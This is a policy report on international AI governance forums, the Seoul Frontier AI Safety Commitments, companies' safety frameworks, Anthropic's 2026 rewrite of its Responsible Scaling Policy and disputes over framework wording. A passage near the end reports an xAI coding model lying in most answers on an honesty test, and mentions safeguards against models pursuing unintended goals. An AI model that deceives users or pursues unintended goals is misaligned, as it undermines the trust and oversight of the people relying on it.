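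The UN has decided to keep the IGF permanently, but no company has committed to attending or donating. According to IGP, advocates of bringing the forum into the UN hoped that more governments would take part and that large technology companies would follow to gain access to them. That is a reasonable guess, but the G7 lunch shows that the largest companies have other ways to reach governments. The first meeting since the decision is due in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026.

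A secure mandate for the forum still has some value for companies that want to take part. In a 2026 statement, the Internet Society cited the cancellation of RightsCon, a large digital rights conference, as a sign of how quickly such meetings can disappear.

### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The General Assembly has also created a separate forum for AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) describes the forum's purpose as exchanging best practices, sharing national and regional experience and building common approaches.

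Companies could contribute before and during the meeting. From January, the UN consulted the private sector, among others, and organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported that the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, invited non-government participants to apply to help chair the thematic discussions. Entry rules were stricter than at the IGF. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes that participants from outside government needed accreditation and that no one could attend in a purely personal capacity.

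It is unclear how many companies attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations, including some from industry. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) says the co-chairs spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. Neither account counts companies separately.

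The Dialogue does not appear to have asked companies for any commitment. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs' summary described emerging agreement on AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and child protection, and the need for cooperation. The co-chairs also noted that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, but their summary includes no pledge for companies to sign. IISD reports that Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities, but nothing suggests that companies had to accept any of them to attend.

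At a follow-up meeting in Geneva, people from civil society, industry and international bodies discussed concrete commitments, including red lines for AI and a principle that it should remain controllable. They hoped to advance these before the Dialogue's second session in New York in May 2027. They also asked for more openness about who shapes the agenda. Without it, outsiders would struggle to tell whether companies had helped keep such commitments off the agenda.

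## Company pledges at the AI summits

Companies have made their best-known international promises about AI at summits rather than at UN meetings. On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to assess its most advanced models for severe risks, to decide in advance how much risk was too much, and to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below that level. Each also promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would do this by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

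Nine of the 16 were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, called this spread of countries a world first in the government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

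Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as the chip designer Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI.

### The eight clauses

AGORA's archived text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered clauses. The first five deal with risk, the sixth with accountability and the last two with transparency.

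Clause I commits companies to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what a model can do, where people will use it, how well its safeguards work and, as appropriate, the results of outside evaluations.

Under clause II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It must monitor how close its models are to these thresholds, explain how it chose them and give specific examples. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, for instance, is reached when a model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, includes this threshold in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), its comparison of published frameworks. Companies make the final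 decision on their thresholds, but should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate.

Clause III covers measures to keep risks below the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting unreleased models from theft. Under Clause IV, the most demanding, a company may continue developing and deploying a model that reaches a threshold only if it judges that its safeguards would bring the remaining risk back below that level. If no safeguards can do so, the company must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Under Clause V, companies promise to keep investing in carrying out the earlier clauses.

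Clause IV is more specific than a general pledge to act responsibly because it identifies something a company will not do. But the company chooses the threshold, decides how to test the model and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. It could comply by setting a threshold so high that none of its models ever came near it. A note at the end of the text partly addresses this by requiring that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but it does not specify who would make that assessment.

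Clause VI covers each company's internal arrangements, including who is responsible for what. Under clause VII, companies publish how they are carrying out the first six clauses. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they should still share it with trusted actors. Under clause VIII, each company explains how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public help assess its risks and its adherence to its framework.

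In an opening passage, the companies also commit to existing good practice, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound. The list closely follows promises several of them made to the White House in 2023.

### No monitor, penalty or way out

No clause makes anyone responsible for checking whether a company has published its framework or followed it. Clause VIII comes closest, but a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so. The text sets out no consequences for a breach.

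Companies may change how they meet the commitments as the science develops, provided they explain their reasons in public updates. They do not have to give notice, obtain anyone's agreement or make the new approach as strict as the old one. There is no procedure for amending the eight clauses themselves.

The Seoul commitments have no procedure for leaving, whereas the ITU requires six months' notice. A signatory could presumably write to the British government, announce its departure or stop complying. The government added the four late signatories by updating a web page and could delete a name in the same way.

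The commitments cover only frontier models, which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A developer whose models had fallen behind its competitors' could argue that the commitments no longer required it to assess anything, and nobody has the authority to decide whether it was right.

Some supporters expected the pledge to need backing from regulation or public scrutiny. In the British announcement, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought the commitments would help prepare the ground for domestic law. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

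According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed as the summit closed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. Under clause II, companies' thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that their home governments have joined, so a shared threshold would, at least in principle, limit how lenient a company's own threshold could be.

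### Who published by the deadline

In March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's was still a draft. At most 12 companies therefore met the deadline, and at most 11 did so with a finished framework. xAI published its full version in August 2025, six months late.

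In December 2025, METR still listed six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. These include all three Chinese signatories and the only one based in the European Union. MiniMax and 01.AI had little chance of meeting the deadline because they signed three days before it, but ten months had passed since then.

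The remaining two companies are harder to classify. IBM summarised its existing AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Counting both would raise the total to 14.

Accounts also differ on Zhipu, now called z.AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, compared eight developers and recorded Zhipu's framework as published and partly implemented. The institute based at least some of its entries on companies' survey answers, which may explain the difference. The best estimate for the end of 2025 is therefore 12 or 13 frameworks from 20 signatories. Any of the others could have published one since, or given a regulator an unpublished version.

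METR is not neutral, since it introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023 and its founder welcomed the Seoul pledge. But anyone can check its count against the companies' websites, and the results are not encouraging for the pledge's supporters.

The deadline probably led some companies to publish frameworks that would otherwise have come later or not at all, although Anthropic and OpenAI had already adopted theirs in 2023, before the summit. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and nine more were on its list by March 2025. Neither the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor California's law on frontier developers was final by then, although companies could already expect regulation. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers that never signed, had published no framework by the end of 2025. This contrast is weak evidence at best that the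 pledge had an effect, because companies already inclined to publish were also more likely to sign.

### What the published frameworks promise

The pledge called for frameworks "focused on severe risks", so publishing a document does not by itself fulfil it. Cohere's framework is mainly about risks to its business customers, such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Cohere sets aside radiological and nuclear weapons and AI systems that copy themselves because it considers research into these dangers immature. The host governments had reason to expect this, since when Cohere signed, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, named disinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns and wanted to concentrate on the risks "most likely to create problems".

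METR's comparison of the 12 frameworks can be used to check them against clauses II and IV. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but these are not all the same companies. Only six frameworks contain all three elements, so fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had published something resembling the central promise. In February 2026, one of the six, Anthropic, dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

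*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used a much stricter standard. Researchers from the non-profit SaferAI marked each framework on 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four areas of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 per cent if it met the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored better than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial marking and two more reviewed every score.

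The table shows METR's findings next to the overall scores.

| Company | Sets capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33 |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18 |
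| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16 |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16 |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11 |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10 |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8 |

Anthropic's 34 per cent is a score against a benchmark that Stelling and colleagues call "aspirational", not the share of its Seoul promises that it kept. They say that the benchmark describes neither current nor achievable practice in the industry. It also includes measures that were not in the pledge. For example, eight of the 12 companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer, but under clause VI companies pledged only to assign roles and responsibilities and provide enough resources.

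A more attainable standard is what other AI companies have already written down. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18 per cent. Some low scores therefore reflect a company's choices more than the immaturity of the field. The gap between the median and the best existing provisions is largest in governance, where companies could borrow long-established methods from banking or nuclear power. It is smallest in risk analysis, where even the best provisions score poorly, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

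Some of the criteria relate directly to the Seoul text. Ten of the 12 frameworks scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how the company decides whether to proceed with a model, which is close to what clause IV requires. But every company scored below 25 per cent for defining, in terms that outsiders could verify, how much risk it would tolerate. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, which makes it difficult to establish whether a company has exceeded its own limits.

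The frameworks also give outside reviewers little independence. G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance, and Anthropic promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its procedures. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

These scores rate documents, so a company with careful practices and a brief policy could score lower than one with a detailed policy it ignored. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual document describing a model and its test results, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Rankings depend heavily on what an assessor measures. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind here, but another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind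 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent for their wider safety work.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. It still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. The timing suggests that the companies revised their frameworks more because of the legal deadlines than because of the Seoul pledge, whose own deadline had passed more than a year earlier.

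### From Paris to New Delhi

The Paris summit gave companies a deadline but did not enforce it. Its final statement commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. It did not list which companies had published a framework, nor did it set a new date for those that had not. Britain, which had announced the pledge with South Korea, did not sign the statement.

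The Seoul commitments had no standard reporting form, and they also competed for attention with a scheme that had one. On the day the four late signatories joined, the OECD launched a tool for companies to report on their compliance with the G7's voluntary code of conduct. Several Seoul signatories supported it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

India, the next host, obtained new pledges on different subjects. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026. Companies pledged to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their AI systems, and to strengthen the testing of those systems in languages and cultural settings that developers have tended to neglect.

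India's information technology ministry, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, said the first commitment should produce evidence on jobs, skills and productivity for policymakers. Both Indian and global developers signed the commitments. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* names Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket among the Indian signatories. None of them had signed at Seoul.

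Neither of the New Delhi promises sets a threshold or commits a company to holding back a model, although Fortune calls them "safety commitments". Breaking them would be less dangerous than breaking clause IV, but they may be easier to keep, because a company can publish usage figures or run tests in Hindi without delaying a product.

Outsiders can check the commitment on multilingual evaluation more easily than the one on usage data. Researchers can test a public model in Tamil or Swahili and compare their results with the company's. Anyone can see whether a company has published information about usage, but only the company holds the underlying records, so readers must trust its choice of what to count. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that signatories kept flexibility over tools and evaluation methods. This makes the pledge easier to apply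 to very different companies, but their results are harder to compare.

*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak et al., 2026) describes the language commitment as clear but non-binding, and as the result of years of research and advocacy. A public promise was already progress for people who had struggled to get the subject onto the agenda.

Usage reports are weaker evidence that the pledge worked. In 2025, before the summit, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published research on how people used their chatbots. Another report from either company would show that it was keeping the pledge, but not that the pledge had changed its behaviour. A first report from a company that had never released such figures would be better evidence.

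### Who looks after the older pledges

No one formally takes over responsibility for a summit pledge when the host changes. The summits have no permanent secretariat, and the Seoul pledge gives future hosts no role, though it uses the French summit as a deadline. Both governments that announced the pledge have since left office.

The UK government still keeps the official list of signatories in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The only recorded change since publication is the addition of the four companies in February 2025. The list does not show which signatories have published a framework or followed one. The British technology ministry did not reply when MLex asked about the new names.

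Non-profits have taken over much of the checking. METR counted the frameworks, SaferAI graded them and the Future of Life Institute compared companies' progress, which is roughly what Garfinkel hoped the pledge would make possible. None of these groups can demand documents or impose a penalty, and each can stop whenever it chooses. If METR stopped updating its list, no signatory would be in breach as a result, but the public would find it harder to tell which signatories had broken their pledges.

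Some participants in the New Delhi process wanted more consistent monitoring. *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, published by Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, calls for standardised monitoring that would let governments, researchers and communities test and verify results. A shared format would help most with promises such as the usage reports, because companies can otherwise choose the figures that suit them.

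California's Senate Bill 53 turns parts of the Seoul pledge into legal requirements. Large frontier developers must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their justification within 30 days. The Seoul text also calls for reasons but sets no deadline. The California law provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to give their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office.

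These rules cover companies that do business in the two jurisdictions and meet the legal definitions, which probably includes most of the companies that had already published. The rules are less likely to cover signatories that published nothing and sell mainly elsewhere, so a successor to the Seoul pledge would make the most difference for those companies.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The most recent company pledge was made outside the summit series. In September 2026, King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to consider whether they could support a common set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, facilitated the confidential talks that followed. Its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announced the result on 4 December.

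The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the ten principles call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits to be distributed fairly, and for humans to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. According to the Ditchley Foundation, they also urge "prudence at the frontier". This is a much looser standard than clause IV of the Seoul commitments, which requires a company to stop in defined circumstances.

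It is unclear whether any company has signed the Dumfries House Principles. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (New Statesman, Ghana, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft agreed to them. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) cites the BBC in naming those three companies, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, as signatories. But *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the document has no list of signatories.

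The foundation's wording supports Faisal. It refers to "participants" from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon who contributed to the principles. George Osborne of OpenAI said the company welcomed them, which is weaker than agreeing to follow them. If there are no signatories, there is no list from which a company could withdraw or be removed, and each company can decide later how closely to associate itself with the text.

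The foundation says only that the principles offer values and limits "against which we might judge our choices". They are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation, and Faisal adds that they create no enforcement mechanism. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said the remaining work is to decide who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, to test and monitor it, and to be able to intervene when something goes wrong. The Seoul signatories had at least promised to publish how they would handle some of these tasks.

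### The proposed Manchester Compact

Four days before the Dumfries House announcement, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. Its four proposed subjects are independent checks, human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and the beneficial use of AI.

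The proposal goes further on checking than either the Seoul commitments or the Dumfries House Principles, but governments still have to negotiate it. An independent check could mean an inspection by a public agency with access to unreleased models, or a review by an auditor whom the company chooses and pays. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law on AI. If that order holds, companies in Britain could have a compact to follow for some time before a British regulator has the power to enforce it.

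## Safety frameworks rewritten after signing

The Seoul commitments call on each signatory to publish a safety framework, but each company writes its own and can rewrite it later. A signatory can therefore remove the parts most likely to cost it money and still publish thresholds and procedures as it promised. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is unusually well documented because the company published the old text, the new text and its reasons.

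### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and later used it to help meet the Seoul pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Each capability threshold had matching safeguards. For example, once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic had to protect it against misuse and theft to a standard called ASL-3.

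If those safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If these were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, where the problem was theft, delete its weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. It would also pause training any equally capable model until the company met the security standard.

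Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described a policy under which Anthropic would stop training unless it could be certain that its AI was safe. The actual policy was more lenient because it asked for adequate safeguards and accepted substitutes.

It also had an escape clause in a footnote near the end. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

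Anthropic changed the policy through its ordinary amendment process and never invoked the footnote. Under that process, the chief executive and the policy's responsible officer propose a change and the board approves it. They must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance, but the policy did not give the trust a veto.

### What replaced the pause

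Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic will keep ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model, are now mostly recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

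Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and it has yet to match them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation that most worries supporters of a pause.

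| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards not ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal of the model or a pause in training | No general promise to pause |
| Careless competitors | A reason to lower safeguards, in a footnote | The main reason for the policy's new structure |
| Security against theft by states | Required at the highest AI research threshold | Recommended to the industry |
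| Public reporting | Summaries when Anthropic deploys a model | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some internal models |
| Publishing a change of policy | Before it takes effect | On or before the day it takes effect |

Anthropic also added duties. It must explain in its Risk Reports whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already pose, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version.

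A second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, contains dated goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) records that the company completed one of them on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to find weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. This is some evidence that a non-binding goal can get work done, although Anthropic set the goal, chose the date and judged the result.

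The 2025 policy included a statement that it helped to satisfy the Seoul commitments. Version 3.0 has no such statement, and it is hard to reconcile with the Seoul clause on halting development when safeguards cannot keep risks below a company's thresholds. Anthropic could argue that its new thresholds mark where the industry should act and are not limits on its own conduct. It also gave public reasons for the change, as called for in the Seoul text, but no one has the authority to decide whether that is enough.

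### Karnofsky's and Kaplan's reasons

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped the evaluation group METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's assessment of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a very costly pause, so staff felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. Karnofsky does not think this pressure led them to make unreasonable judgments.

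In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) stated on 10 February 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that threshold, along with the duty to argue publicly that the company had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels.

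Karnofsky's second argument is that Anthropic could not realistically meet the higher requirements. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure the models against state-backed attackers in that time without stopping development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

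In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) supports this point by citing a finding by the research organisation RAND that SL5, RAND's top security level, is "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the standard the old policy named for its highest thresholds corresponds to SL4, one level lower. Anthropic had said that it might need more than that standard, so the RAND finding is relevant, but it does not show that the policy's actual requirement was impossible.

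Karnofsky's third argument is that some companies close behind Anthropic would treat a pause there as an opportunity. A pause might not alarm governments either, because developers often cannot show through testing that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, but nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

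Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher reports the remark in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks companies' safety policies.

### The critics' case

In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one critic argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time, and recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Another thought that readers had reason to expect adjustments to the safeguards, but not the removal of the pause itself, and added that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Someone replied that few had given specifics.

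The policy texts partly support each side. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic always had language warning that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The 2025 text does include such language, but in the original version Williams and Freund found only a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was likely to cause imminent global catastrophe. That exception was in force when Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Anthropic broadened it in the policy's second version that October.

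The critics are also right about emphasis, since the 2025 policy put the promise in its first sentence and the escape clause in footnote 17. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He himself expected large revisions, but this is weak evidence of what the company had promised because, as the critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out, he did not work there when it first made the commitments.

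The texts do not show that Anthropic broke the old policy. It changed the rules through its published procedure, before declaring that any model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. This may not reassure people who relied on the promise.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but became more favourable as they studied it. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an open admission to a promise the company would not keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a pause commitment would have brought far more scrutiny than publishing a worrying Risk Report. They also suggest commitments Anthropic could have made alone with little downside, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

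Anthropic has kept amending the policy, and the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions in 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight. Since April, for instance, the trust has been able to request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Another amendment that month clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit.

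Anthropic used that freedom in November. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that the company was delaying its next model to develop new protections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. The pause applies to general release, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), so it is narrower than the old promise to stop training.

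The delay shows that a company can hold back a model without a rule requiring it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, which weakens the claim that any unilateral delay would be commercially ruinous. But six weeks is a much easier test than the years Karnofsky had in mind. Anthropic could also have released the model on schedule without breaking any promise to pause.

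### Three disputes over wording

A company can also leave its framework unchanged and argue about what it requires. Gallagher describes three such disputes, and summarises the companies' answers.

The clearest case involves xAI, because it set a numerical limit. In August 2025, the company published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher mentions no such exemption in the framework and argues that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison makes sense only if it is the rate of lying.

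In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Deep in its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. But OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure that ability, so on its reading a model could need the safeguards without the company being able to establish this. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the original wording was not ambiguous.

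Google's case is less certain. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later said that Google had run further tests and found nothing to prevent a release.

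The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which is plausible but unproven. Even if that is true, Google may have kept its promise, because the passage Gallagher quotes mentions carrying out evaluations but not publishing them. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google kept it without seeing the further tests.

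In all three cases, the company had released the model before the argument began, and only the company could act on the answer.

### The summer 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute publishes a broader outside assessment, the AI Safety Index, twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June from public documents, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies in each area from A to F against absolute standards. The experts chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades without publishing the individual ones.

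| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework | Seoul signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D− | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
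| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | Yes |

Two of the three companies that failed overall had signed at Seoul. Z.ai, a signatory, scored almost the same as Alibaba, which never signed. The institute now lists Z.ai as having no published framework, which matches METR's count.

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and it urged Anthropic to reverse its version 3.0 change. Yet Anthropic's overall grade was C+ both before and after the rewrite, and its framework still had the best grade. A company can evidently drop its most demanding promise and remain in first place if its competitors promise or disclose less.

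The grades depend partly on the institute's own priorities. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025. The index is more useful for comparing companies' general approaches to safety than for deciding whether one broke a particular promise.

### What state law adds

New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, requires large frontier developers by law to publish a safety framework and follow it. Without such a law, a company that ignores its framework mainly risks criticism. But California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for these companies. Gallagher put Anthropic's annual revenue in early 2026 at close to $20 billion, and at that rate it would take in $1 million in less than half an hour.

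The laws largely let developers decide what their frameworks contain. Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law shortly before it took effect. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic openly separates the two. In version 3.0 of the policy, it calls the policy voluntary and says it will address differing legal requirements in other documents.

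Anthropic could therefore remove the pause from its voluntary policy without changing the compliance document it had written for California. The state's requirement to explain changes within 30 days would presumably apply only to that document.

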